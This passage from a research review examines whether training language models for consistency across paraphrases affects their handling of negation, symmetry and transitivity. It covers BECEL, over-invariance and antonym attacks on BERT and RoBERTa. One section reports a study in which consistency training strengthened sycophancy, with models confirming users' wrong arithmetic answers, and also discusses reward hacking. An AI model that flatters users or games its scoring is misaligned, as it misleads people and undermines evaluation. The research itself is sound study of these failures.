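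*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) uses this method to make a model's advice more uniform. The versions of each prompt differ in the user's gender, not in phrasing, although the paper describes them as semantically equivalent. For example, two versions ask which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI, but one adds "I am a boy" and the other "I am a girl".

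Prabhune and colleagues use the reward R = αH + βF, where the weights α and β add up to one. H increases with a response's Shannon entropy, which here measures how varied the symbols in the text are. They use entropy as a stand-in for how informative a response is, so that the model does not become consistent by giving short, empty answers. F is higher when the responses to the two versions of the prompt have similar entropy.

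F therefore does not measure whether the responses agree. "Choose MIT, not Stanford" and "Choose Stanford, not MIT" give opposite advice but contain the same symbols and have the same entropy, so a model could get the highest possible consistency score while contradicting itself.

Prabhune and colleagues trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on questions about jobs and investments. Before training, the average entropy on new questions about jobs was 4.56 for the male versions and 4.62 for the female versions. After training, it was 4.56 for both. On investments, the gap shrank from 0.21 to 0.03. This is weak evidence of greater consistency even by their own measure, because neither original gap was statistically significant. They left paraphrases to future work and did not test logical consistency.

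### Merging the gradients of different wordings

Training on many wordings at once can be inefficient because different wordings can push the model's weights in opposite directions. Sadrieh (2026) measured this in a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, using models that were learning to follow differently worded instructions. The thesis compared gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to each weight from each training example. For 57 percent of the weights in a Llama model with one billion parameters, at least two wordings produced gradients in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the gradients, which cancels about a fifth of their magnitude.

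Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES method resolves these conflicts one weight at a time. It first removes the smallest 20 percent of each wording's gradients. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining gradients and averages only those with the same sign as the total. Suppose three wordings give a weight gradients of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5. The total is positive, so Prompt-TIES leaves out −0.5 and averages the other two, which gives 0.4 instead of the ordinary average of 0.1. A variant called Prompt-DARE removes gradients at random instead of by size.

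Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks. On the two smallest models, both merging methods roughly halved how much a model's score on the same example varied between wordings. The one-billion-parameter Llama became less accurate than with ordinary training on many wordings, but the smallest Qwen model did not. The merging methods lost their advantage on two models with eight billion parameters. Sadrieh had trained these larger models using small sets of added weights, which may be harder to merge this way.

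Steadier answers were not always more accurate. Sadrieh examined six examples on which the ordinary model's answers had varied most. The merged model gave the same answer under every wording in four of them, but in one of those four it was wrong every time. Simply training on all the wordings mixed together gave the best accuracy on three of the four models but did not reliably reduce variation.

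The thesis also tests a consistency loss similar to the one for ParaRel. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. This divergence is about 0.09 for the two *Seinfeld* distributions, out of a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. On the Llama models, this loss produced the closest agreement of any method on new examples of the training tasks, but the advantage disappeared on unseen tasks. Overall, it was the best method on the larger Llama model, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single wording.

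The ParaRel loss improved consistency on unseen relations, but those relations used the same kind of short fill-in sentence as the training data. Sadrieh's unseen tasks were much less similar to the training tasks, which may be why the gain did not carry over to them.

Several of Sadrieh's test datasets cover entailment, or whether one sentence follows from another. But Sadrieh scored each answer for correctness and for stability across wordings. These scores don't measure whether a model's answers agree with what its other answers imply.

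### When the stable behavior is bad

Consistency training can also strengthen behavior that developers don't want. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. In five of the methods, which are not paraphrase training, a model produces its own training answers, for example by choosing the response it is most confident in or by revising a draft. The other two are closer to paraphrase training and teach the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue.

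Consistency training reduced reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, in 63 percent of runs. It reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow examples such as risky financial advice leads to broader harmful behavior, in 72 percent. But it reduced sycophancy in only 25 percent of runs and usually made it worse. The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18.

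Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes behavior that varies between responses but reinforces behavior that stays the same. When they compared training answers from a smaller and a larger model, the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic models often agreed with the user in the answers used as training targets, so the training taught them to agree more. Africa and Mani did not test logical consistency, but by the same reasoning, if a model affirms both a claim and its negation under every wording, training it on its own answers could reinforce both.

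In their experiments, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base Llama models but hardly changed in the versions already trained to follow instructions. A control that trained models on a single response of their own, without selecting for consistency, also reduced reward hacking, so the demand for consistency may not have caused that improvement. The control did not increase sycophancy, which suggests that the way the consistency methods select or revise answers contributed to the increase.

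## How do paraphrase-trained models do on negation, symmetry and transitivity?

In the most direct test so far, two models trained on paraphrases became slightly more consistent across paraphrases but not more logically consistent overall. One of them got much worse at changing its answer when "not" or an antonym reversed the meaning of a question. Some scores for symmetry and transitivity rose and others fell. The test used a single model from 2019 and has several weaknesses, but there appears to be no newer test that trains a generative model on paraphrases and then checks its logical consistency.

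In *Improving Language Models’ Meaning Understanding and Consistency by Learning Conceptual Roles*, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023) tested paraphrase-trained models as baselines for a different method, which trains a model on dictionary definitions. They measured the results with BECEL, a benchmark by Jang and colleagues.

### How BECEL tests consistency

BECEL changes items from existing datasets and compares a model's answers before and after the change. Jang and Lukasiewicz used five of its seven datasets. The table gives the number of changed items of each kind.

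| Dataset | Task | Paraphrased | Negated | Swapped | Chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 1,076 | 401 | – | – |
| MRPC | decide whether two sentences mean the same | 202 | 290 | 3,668 | – |
| RTE | decide whether one sentence follows from another | 248 | 153 | 1,241 | – |
| SNLI | decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 4,406 | 2,204 | 3,237 | 2,375 |
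| WiC | decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 140 | – | 5,428 | 3,162 |

Jang and colleagues made the paraphrases with QuillBot, a rewriting tool that can change a sentence's structure as well as its words. Three people rated each pair of sentences from 1 to 5 for similarity in meaning, and the researchers kept pairs that averaged at least 4.

The negated items were made by inserting words such as "not" or by replacing an adjective or adverb with its antonym. Only items with an average similarity of at most 2 were kept, and ambiguous or ungrammatical ones were then removed by hand. In one SNLI item, the first sentence describes a man in a blue shirt relaxing on rocks. "A man is wearing a blue shirt" follows from it and "A man is not wearing a blue shirt" contradicts it, so a consistent model has to change its answer. Only items whose correct answer is positive, such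 as "true" or "entailment", were negated, because negation does not reliably change the other answers. For example, if the description leaves open whether the man is a tourist, negating "The man is a tourist" does not change the answer.

The swapped items reverse the order of two sentences. In MRPC and WiC, the order never matters. Entailment is not symmetric, so the researchers swapped only contradictory pairs in SNLI and only pairs without entailment in RTE. They had found that the first sentence in RTE is always more specific, so the second should not entail it.

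BECEL builds the swapped items for RTE, MRPC and WiC from training examples, because the test sets are small. A model has therefore already seen these sentences in their original order, with the correct answers. Its symmetry score partly reflects whether it still gives a memorized answer when the order is swapped.

A chained item combines two others. In WiC, "strike" has the same meaning in "strike a medal" and "strike coins" but a different one in "a bullet struck him". A model that gets both comparisons right should also answer that "strike" has different meanings in the medal and bullet examples.

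The chains in SNLI are less sound. One of their two rules is that if P entails H and contradicts Z, then H contradicts Z, which is not a valid inference. For example, "The old man is drinking juice" entails "The man is drinking juice" and contradicts "The man is young", but a man drinking juice could be young. Jang and colleagues noticed that the rules failed for some items and kept only the items that at least two of three annotators accepted.

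### Scoring only what the model got right

The inconsistency score is the share of items on which a model breaks the rule. Under the original BECEL score, a negated pair counted even if the model got the original item wrong. Jang and Lukasiewicz counted only pairs whose original item the model judged correctly, for the reason given earlier in the pizza delivery example. They did the same for symmetry in SNLI and RTE, where the rule depends on the label.

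This choice greatly affects the scores on some datasets. Jang's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Developing Trustworthy Language Models with Consistent Predictions* (2024), applied it to the models from the original BECEL study. For RoBERTa-large on RTE, negation inconsistency fell from 24.6 to 13.0 percent and symmetry inconsistency from 11.6 to 2.2 percent. A drawback is that models that make different errors are scored on different items.

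### The two paraphrase-trained models

Both models start from RoBERTa-large, a masked model similar to BERT with 355 million parameters. Sem-Aug uses paraphrase augmentation, so it trains on the original examples and on reworded copies with the same labels. Sem-CR adds a consistency loss modeled on that of Elazar and colleagues. Its total loss is

L = L_CE + λ JS(o, p),

where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions for an original example o and its paraphrase p. Jang and Lukasiewicz tried values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for the weight λ and kept the best model. The cross-entropy term discourages the constant answers that the consistency term alone would allow.

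The paraphrases came from TextAttack, a program that generates variations of a text. It replaced 15 percent of the words with close neighbors in an embedding space, which represents words as points. This one keeps synonyms close together and antonyms far apart, but a neighbor is not always a synonym. For example, "A man is drinking juice" became "A man is alcohol juice" and kept its original label.

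### Results

The table compares both models with RoBERTa-large after ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only the original examples. The figures are percentages of inconsistent answers, so lower is better.

| Test | Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Sem-Aug | Sem-CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | BoolQ | 8.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| | MRPC | 6.2 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| | RTE | 7.8 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| | SNLI | 9.2 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
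| | WiC | 10.6 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Negation | BoolQ | 45.9 | 44.1 | 67.6 |
| | MRPC | 78.9 | 80.4 | 78.7 |
| | RTE | 7.0 | 12.1 | 13.8 |
| | SNLI | 7.8 | 17.9 | 16.9 |
| Symmetry | MRPC | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| | RTE | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| | SNLI | 9.2 | 10.2 | 11.8 |
| | WiC | 5.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Transitivity | SNLI | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| | WiC | 11.5 | 11.2 | 11.6 |

Both models became more consistent across paraphrases on all five datasets, by 0.2 to 4 percentage points, but they usually became less consistent on negation. Sem-CR's negation inconsistency rose from 45.9 to 67.6 percent on BoolQ and from 7.0 to 13.8 percent on RTE. Sem-Aug also got worse on RTE but stayed about the same on BoolQ. On MRPC, negation consistency barely changed for either model. The ordinary model, without paraphrase training, gave the same answer for 79 percent of the negated pairs there, so it was already largely ignoring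 negation.

The WiC results best support the idea that paraphrase training also improves logical consistency. Sem-CR improved paraphrase consistency most on WiC, and symmetry inconsistency also fell, from 5.9 to 3.8 percent, but transitivity did not improve.

Jang and Lukasiewicz conclude that both methods did substantially worse on the other types of consistency, but that is relative to their own dictionary-trained model. Results relative to ordinary fine-tuning are more mixed. Seven logical tests remain after excluding SNLI, where both models failed for reasons discussed below. Sem-Aug did better than ordinary fine-tuning on four of them and worse on three, while Sem-CR did better on two and worse on five. Several of these differences are tiny.

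Both models used the same paraphrasing method, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of the consistency loss. On BoolQ, adding the loss reduced paraphrase inconsistency by only 0.4 points but raised negation inconsistency by 23.5. Its effect on negation inconsistency was small elsewhere, with an increase of 1.7 points on RTE and decreases of 1.7 on MRPC and 1.0 on SNLI.

### How well the results hold up

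The paraphrase training had little effect even on paraphrases. Sem-CR's gain over ordinary fine-tuning amounts to about six of the 1,076 paraphrased questions in BoolQ, two of 248 items in RTE and less than one of 202 in MRPC. One likely reason is that the training paraphrases only replaced words, while the test paraphrases also changed sentence structure. Jang and colleagues had seen this problem in an earlier experiment, which did not test negation. They trained the smaller RoBERTa-base on two other kinds of word replacement, and about 45 percent of the inconsistent predictions involved differently structured sentences.

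The gains in paraphrase consistency were so small that any transfer to logic would probably be small too, so the lack of a general logical improvement is weak evidence against transfer. The increases in negation inconsistency may be more informative, but they could have causes other than the paraphrases.

One possible cause is a difference in training settings. Jang and Lukasiewicz trained ordinary models in two ways, by updating all the weights or by adding a small set of trainable weights (low-rank training). They don't say which method they used for Sem-Aug and Sem-CR. The original BECEL study also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, but with fewer passes through the data and different batch sizes. The next table shows how much the scores vary between these three setups, none of which used paraphrases.

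| Test | All weights | Low-rank | BECEL study | Sem-Aug | Sem-CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ negation | 45.9 | 43.3 | 41.5 | 44.1 | 67.6 |
| MRPC negation | 78.9 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 80.4 | 78.7 |
| RTE negation | 7.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 | 12.1 | 13.8 |
| MRPC symmetry | 2.6 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| RTE symmetry | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| WiC symmetry | 5.9 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

On RTE, ordinary fine-tuning in the BECEL study gave a negation inconsistency of 13.0 percent, about the same as the paraphrase-trained models, so the apparent harm could come from the settings. The negation test is also small, with at most 153 negated pairs, so an increase of 6.8 points is about ten pairs. Jang marks the low-rank model's 7.0 percent as significantly better than the best baseline's score, but the significance test only accounts for variation between repeated runs, not for the choice of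 settings.

The improvement in symmetry on WiC is also doubtful, because low-rank training without paraphrases gave an inconsistency of 3.0 percent, lower than that of either paraphrase-trained model.

Sem-CR's result on BoolQ is harder to dismiss, because its negation inconsistency of 67.6 percent is far above the 41.5 to 45.9 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. The increase is up to 87 of the 401 negated questions. But negation results on BoolQ can also be sensitive to training settings. Switching RoBERTa-base from full to low-rank training, with no paraphrases in training, raised its negation inconsistency from 43.2 to 59.9 percent, while paraphrase inconsistency rose by less than one point. Jang and Lukasiewicz report Sem-CR's result for only one value of λ, so it is also unclear whether negation gets worse as the consistency loss gets more weight.

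Another weakness of the negation test is that every original answer is positive. A model that starts to favor "true" will therefore repeat its answer more often on the negated questions, even if it understands "not" as well as before. Negating questions whose correct answer is "false" would help separate this bias from a worse understanding of "not". RTE has a similar problem, because a shift toward answering "entailment" would increase inconsistency for both negation and symmetry, and both did increase.

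Negative questions can also be ambiguous in English. Many people would answer "yes" to "Is Rome not the capital of Italy?" to confirm that it is. The manual review should have removed some of these questions. Any that remain could inflate every model's score, but they alone would not explain why Sem-CR's score rose so much.

The SNLI results are of little use because both models were only about 56 percent accurate on that task, compared with 93 percent for the low-rank model trained without paraphrases. Jang and Lukasiewicz blame faulty paraphrases, and Jang adds that SNLI's training set, with about 500,000 examples, would contain many of them. This explanation seems incomplete, and a more general failure of training seems at least as likely. The models also trained on the correct originals, and in the BECEL study a different model, ELECTRA-large, reached 85.6 percent on SNLI after training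 on only 6,000 examples. Two of the three imperfect paraphrases listed in the 2023 paper also look harmless, since they replace "fantastic" with "terrific" and "tram" with "streetcar".

The breakdown also shows why the low transitivity scores on SNLI are not a good sign. A chain counts only if the model got both of its original pairs right. If errors were random, about a third of the chains would count at 56 percent accuracy, compared with 86 percent at 93 percent accuracy. Yet both models were more consistent across paraphrases than the ordinary one, so the paraphrase score did not reveal the problem.

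The only result that holds up is a large increase in negation inconsistency on BoolQ after training with a consistency loss. The increase did not occur with augmentation alone, and its cause is uncertain. The rest of the experiment offers no good evidence that paraphrase training improves logical consistency, and doesn't establish that it usually does harm.

Even a cleaner version of this experiment would leave much of the question open, because all five tasks are classification tasks that don't require the model to recall facts such as Pauw's birthplace. In BoolQ, the model answers a question from a given passage, and in the other four tasks it compares two sentences. The experiment therefore can't show whether training makes the model use the same stored fact to answer different questions. BECEL also has no direct test of entailment consistency.

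### Evidence from generative models

Researchers have since trained generative models on paraphrases, but apparently no study has then tested those models on negation, symmetry or transitivity. Choi and Yu and colleagues measured performance only across paraphrases. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) describes versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 trained on GPT-4's consistent answers to reworded questions. These models would be good candidates for a direct test. In a thesis, Jang tests ChatGPT and GPT-4 on BECEL but doesn't train them on paraphrases. Yoon and colleagues train a current model to handle negation better, but they use negated questions, so their results don't show what training on paraphrases alone would do.

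The closest evidence concerns instruction tuning. In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) compared Meta's generative model LLaMA-7b with ten versions of it, each tuned on a different set of instructions. They suggest that such tuning could make a model less sensitive to wording because the data contain many wordings of the same request. They fine-tuned all eleven models on four of the BECEL tasks, then measured their consistency.

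All ten tuned versions were more consistent than the original on both paraphrases and negation. Average consistency rose from 84.7 percent to between 84.8 and 89.4 percent on paraphrases, and from 42.3 percent to between 42.8 and 51.9 percent on negation.

The negation average includes WiC, however, where negating a sentence does not change the meaning of the word being tested. The original LLaMA kept its answer for 93 percent of these pairs, which is the right behavior but counts as inconsistent. Without WiC, the original's negation consistency was 54.2 percent. Nine of the ten tuned versions still scored higher, up to 65.4 percent, and the tenth scored about the same. Only three of the ten versions were more symmetric than the original, averaged over the four tasks.

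These results are some evidence that a model can improve on paraphrases and negation together, but probably not that one improvement causes the other. The version tuned on GPT-4's responses gained only 0.1 points on paraphrases but 5.3 on negation. The three versions with the best negation scores were also the three most accurate, so general improvement at the tasks may explain much of the gain. Instruction data also contain far more than paraphrases, and some of the sets include reasoning exercises.

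Another experiment suggests that training for one kind of consistency may not improve another, even when both require the answer to stay the same. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes a version of GPT-3.5 that researchers trained to resist sycophancy, so its reasoning would not shift toward an answer the user suggested. They asked it 600 questions, each worded ten ways, and measured the entropy of its answers, which is zero if a model gives the same answer to every wording. The entropy was 1.01 bits for the original GPT-3.5 and 1.10 bits for both the trained model and a control. GPT-4 scored 0.76 bits, so a lower score was possible.

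## Can training for invariance make a model overlook negation and opposites?

Training a model to keep its answer when only the wording changes can also make it keep its answer when the meaning changes, a failure known as over-invariance. In the clearest experiment, models that had learned to ignore synonym swaps became 5 to 11 percentage points more likely to be fooled by antonym swaps. A milder form of the training caused almost none of this harm, and models trained on both synonyms and opposites resisted both kinds of swap better than ordinary models did.

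### Opposites can look closer than paraphrases

A negated sentence usually shares nearly all its words with the original, while a good paraphrase may share few, so word overlap is a poor guide to whether two sentences mean the same thing. The same problem appears in embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent sentences. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

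*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". One embedding model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 to the original and the negation 0.94. Of nine models, eight rated the negation as more similar than the paraphrase, and the ninth rated them equally. Across a larger set of sentences, the negation was rated more similar than a near-exact paraphrase in about 23 percent of cases, and more similar than a looser paraphrase in about half.

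Antonyms cause similar trouble. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *CLINE*, took 9,626 sentences from film reviews and replaced one word in each with a synonym or an antonym. BERT's embeddings placed the synonym version closer to the original than the antonym version in at most 47 percent of cases, which is worse than guessing. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) also reports that, in two models that match text to sound recordings, a negated query was at least as close to its affirmative counterpart as to a true paraphrase.

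Some newer embedding models do much better. Cao also used a test in which a model must pick the true paraphrase from three sentences with negations and antonyms. A model built on the language model Qwen2-7B was right 82 percent of the time, but another of similar size was right only 59 percent of the time.

### How invariance can spread to an opposite

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the embedding model MPNet scored "Global warming is real" as more similar to its opposite, "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81), than to a near-paraphrase, "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). Training a model to give the same answer for every sentence at least as similar as the near-paraphrase would therefore also train it to give the same answer for the opposite.

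Suppose a model represents each sentence by two numbers, one for its phrasing and one for its polarity (whether it affirms or denies a claim). The model answers "true" if its score, 2 × polarity − phrasing, is positive.

| Sentence | Phrasing | Polarity | Distance from original | Score before training | Score if training removes phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real. | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
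| There is no doubt that global warming is real. | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Global warming is a hoax. | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Before training, the model accepts the original but rejects the paraphrase. Training could fix this by removing the effect of phrasing on the score, in which case the model would still reject the opposite. Training could also make the model answer "true" to every sentence within a distance of 1 from the original. The model would then accept the paraphrase, but it would also accept the opposite, which is only 0.8 away. A penalty that compares only the original and the paraphrase would be the same for both solutions.

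Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers. Some classifiers come with a mathematical proof that no sufficiently small change to an image can alter their output. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found changes within that limit that made people assign the image to a different class. Because the classifier's output could not change, its answer for the altered image was wrong.

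### Synonym training and antonym attacks

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested for the same trade-off in BERT and RoBERTa. Their main dataset was MNLI, a set of sentence pairs with the same labels as SNLI (entailment, contradiction or neither). They used two automated attacks on items that the model had classified correctly:

- The synonym attack replaces any number of words with similar ones and succeeds if the model changes its answer.
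- The antonym attack replaces one word with its antonym and succeeds if the model keeps its answer.

In one item, BERT correctly predicted that "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles" follows from a sentence saying that employers are still driving. The synonym attack replaced "continued" with "incessant" and, in the other sentence, "employers" with "employer", which changed BERT's answer. The antonym attack replaced only "Employers" with "employee" in the quoted sentence, and BERT still predicted with 99.5 percent confidence that it followed.

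Chen, Ji and Evans compared ordinary training with two existing methods for resisting synonym attacks. SAFER randomly replaces words with synonyms at every training step and keeps the original label. A2T, a more traditional method, adds training examples with synonym swaps designed to fool the model. The table also includes the researchers' own method, balanced adversarial training. All figures are percentages, and lower attack success is better.

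| Model | Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| | A2T | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| | SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| | Balanced | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| | A2T | 87.0 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| | SAFER | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| | Balanced | 87.4 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

SAFER cut the success rate of synonym attacks by more than two thirds, but the success rate of antonym attacks rose by about 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Accuracy on the original items barely changed for BERT and fell by only 1.6 points for RoBERTa, so a standard test would have given little sign of the problem. On QQP, a dataset of question pairs that may be duplicates, the success rate of antonym attacks rose by 5 to 6 points for both models.

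A2T gave roughly half the protection against synonym attacks, and the success rate of antonym attacks on MNLI changed by only about one point in either direction. On QQP, the success rate fell by almost 9 points for BERT and rose by 2 for RoBERTa. A model can therefore become considerably more resistant to synonym swaps without consistently becoming less sensitive to antonyms.

The evidence is weaker for negation than for antonyms. Chen, Ji and Evans also attacked the models by adding or removing "not". SAFER made this attack more successful on QQP but had no significant effect on MNLI. The rise in negation errors on BoolQ under Sem-CR is also consistent with over-invariance, though its cause is uncertain.

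The antonym results have a weakness too, because some antonym swaps don't change the right answer. Chen, Ji and Evans give the example of "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun". Replacing "great" with "bad" makes the sentence odd, but it still implies that "we should have some outdoor activities". A model is right to keep its answer here, but the test counts that as a successful attack. Some of SAFER's apparent harm could therefore come from cases where the model was right not to change its answer.

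Wang and colleagues had avoided this problem a year earlier by using test items that people had edited to change the correct answer. They studied FreeLB, a method that slightly alters a sentence's word embeddings during training but keeps its label. FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy under synonym attacks by 3.2 points on film reviews and 7.5 on SNLI, but lowered its accuracy on the edited items by 2.1 and 1.6 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited items fell by only 0.4 and 0.6 points. All four losses are much smaller than the effects of SAFER.

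### Training on opposites as well

The remedy of Chen, Ji and Evans is to show the model both kinds of swap. For each sentence x, they generate a synonym version xₛ and an antonym version xₐ. The more successful of their two training losses is

L = L_class + λ max(0, d(x, xₛ) + m − d(x, xₐ)),

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss, d is the distance between the model's representations of two sentences, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is zero only if the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin m. Losses of this type are called contrastive.

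For the global warming sentences, subtracting MPNet's similarities from 1 gives a distance of 0.22 for the paraphrase and 0.19 for the opposite. With the margin of 1 that Chen, Ji and Evans used, the term is 0.22 + 1 − 0.19 = 1.03. If training moved the paraphrase to 0.15 and the opposite to 0.61, the term would fall to 0.54.

On MNLI, balanced training reduced the success rate of antonym attacks by 23 percentage points for both BERT and RoBERTa, compared with ordinary training. It reduced the success rate of synonym attacks by 11 points for BERT but only 3 for RoBERTa. However, it lacks most of SAFER's protection against synonym attacks, which succeeded against RoBERTa 27.5 percent of the time after balanced training and 10.0 percent after SAFER.

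The training and the test used the same kind of antonym swap, so these results don't show that the models learned to handle opposites in general. The attack also counts only cases where the answer stays the same, so it cannot detect a model that reacts too strongly to antonyms.

CLINE, the method of Wang and colleagues, applies a similar idea before a model learns any particular task. They continued RoBERTa's general training on books and Wikipedia, and generated a similar and an opposite version of each passage by replacing words. Their contrastive loss is

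L = −ln [s(x, xₛ) / (s(x, xₛ) + s(x, xₐ))],

where s is larger for more similar representations. If both versions are equally similar to the original, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. It approaches zero as the synonym version becomes much more similar than the opposite.

CLINE improved RoBERTa's average accuracy by 1.6 points on items that people had edited to change the answer and by 0.5 points under synonym attacks. The gains are small, but improving one kind of robustness did not reduce the other.

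Most of CLINE's improvement over RoBERTa depended on the constructed opposites. Wang and colleagues measured how often a model correctly answered both an original BoolQ question and its edited versions. RoBERTa scored 43.9 percent and CLINE 47.8 percent, but CLINE scored only 44.5 percent when random sentences replaced the opposites in training. A model can easily distinguish a random sentence by its topic, so it doesn't have to notice a single changed word.

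Truong and colleagues used more varied negations. They had GPT-3.5 write negated versions of about 31,000 sentences, along with hedged versions containing words such as "probably". They trained MPNet to place the hedged versions closer to the originals than the negated ones. Training lowered the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39, and raised the similarity between the first sentence and a near-paraphrase from 0.78 to 0.85.

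The trained model also improved on NevIR, which tests whether a model can match two contrasting queries to the right documents. Its score rose from 8 to 41 percent, where guessing would give 25. But making a model more sensitive to negation can reduce its general performance. The model's average over 56 general datasets fell slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1, and its general document retrieval score fell more, from 43.1 to 35.8.

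### Evidence that paraphrases need not cause harm

Paraphrases can even help a model with negation, depending on how developers use them. Rezaei and Blanco (2024), in *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding*, rewrote negated sentences without the negation, for example by changing "uninhabited" to "vacant". They added these rewrites to the input of RoBERTa-large, which answered questions about passages from CondaQA, a dataset that tests reasoning about negation.

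Adding the affirmative rewrites raised accuracy from 64.9 to 67.1 percent, a statistically significant gain. Adding an ordinary paraphrase, which could still contain a negation, raised it only to 65.7 percent. But when Rezaei and Blanco trained with the affirmative rewrites and left them out of the test, accuracy fell to 62.8 percent, below the original level. The model seems to have learned to rely on the rewrites rather than to understand negation better on its own. Their method also doesn't penalize different answers, so it provides only weak evidence about whether a consistency loss causes over-invariance.

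*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the question. The study used OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA's developers had trained it on one fixed instruction per task. In simulation, it completed 85.6 percent of attempts with the original instructions but only 47.6 percent with paraphrases.

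Li, Tan and colleagues trained the model further on the same demonstrations, using 210 phrasings of ten tasks. Its success rate with paraphrases rose to 83.6 percent and was equally high on phrasings withheld from training. A control model given the same amount of extra training, but only on the original instructions, reached 50.8 percent.

A robot could achieve this by ignoring the instruction and guessing the task from the scene. To test this, Li, Tan and colleagues gave the model the instruction for a different task and checked whether it still completed the original one. It did so in 2.4 percent of attempts before the paraphrase training and 2.8 percent afterward. In both cases, about 97 percent of its success depended on getting the right instruction.

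The test is fairly demanding, because the ten tasks use the same objects and differ only in the phrase that identifies which of two black bowls to pick up. In a second set, which has ten different goals in one scene, the trained model never completed the original task when given the wrong instruction. But neither set tests negation, so a model could distinguish all these tasks and still mishandle "do not pick up the bowl".

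### When over-invariance is likely

The risk depends partly on how strongly the training pushes for invariance. When Chen, Ji and Evans trained with SAFER in smaller batches, synonym attacks succeeded less often and antonym attacks more often. They also tested a version of their own method with separate weights for pulling synonym versions closer and pushing antonym versions away. Increasing the synonym weight made antonym attacks more successful. These results are better evidence about the effect of strength than the comparison of SAFER with A2T, because those two methods also differ in other ways.

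At the extreme, training for invariance can make a model ignore the question. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* describes a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. After training with only a consistency loss, it answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. When training also penalized wrong answers, the share of paraphrases that changed the model's answer still fell from 14.6 to 4.4 percent, and accuracy stayed about the same.

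Strong paraphrase training might also make a model handle negation worse by making it more confident. Yoon and colleagues found that models were more likely to repeat an answer after the prompt was negated if they had been more confident in that answer originally. If paraphrase training raises confidence without improving how models respond to "not", it could make this repetition more common. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

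A faulty paraphrase can also directly teach a model to ignore a change of meaning. SAFER's synonyms came from words close together in GloVe, an older set of word embeddings. Such embeddings often place antonyms near each other, so unless the researchers corrected for this, some of the "synonyms" may have been opposites.

Questions about absence are especially risky for invariance training. *PSF-Med* (2026), a benchmark of reworded medical questions, excludes pairs such as "Is there X?" and "Is X absent?", which need opposite answers. Penalizing different answers to such a pair would train the model to contradict itself. But valid rewordings that shifted between presence and absence changed models' answers in 25 to 35 percent of cases, the highest rate for any type of rewording. Leaving out all rewordings of this type would therefore remove some of the most useful training examples.

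Faulty paraphrases do less damage when the training also contains other information about the right answer. Only 64 percent of Rezaei and Blanco's most helpful rewrites preserved the meaning, but the model also received the original sentence. In the robot study, one author judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases used for evaluation changed the task, even though an AI judge had approved them. The training data probably had similar flaws, but each instruction came with a demonstration of the correct movements.

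The robot data also had examples in which a different instruction required different behavior, so a model that ignored the instruction would have failed to reproduce many of the demonstrations. Training only on paraphrases of each question, with a penalty for disagreement, does not teach a model to respond to changes in meaning. Adding an explicit consistency penalty to the robot training brought no measurable benefit, so varied wordings with correct targets were enough there.

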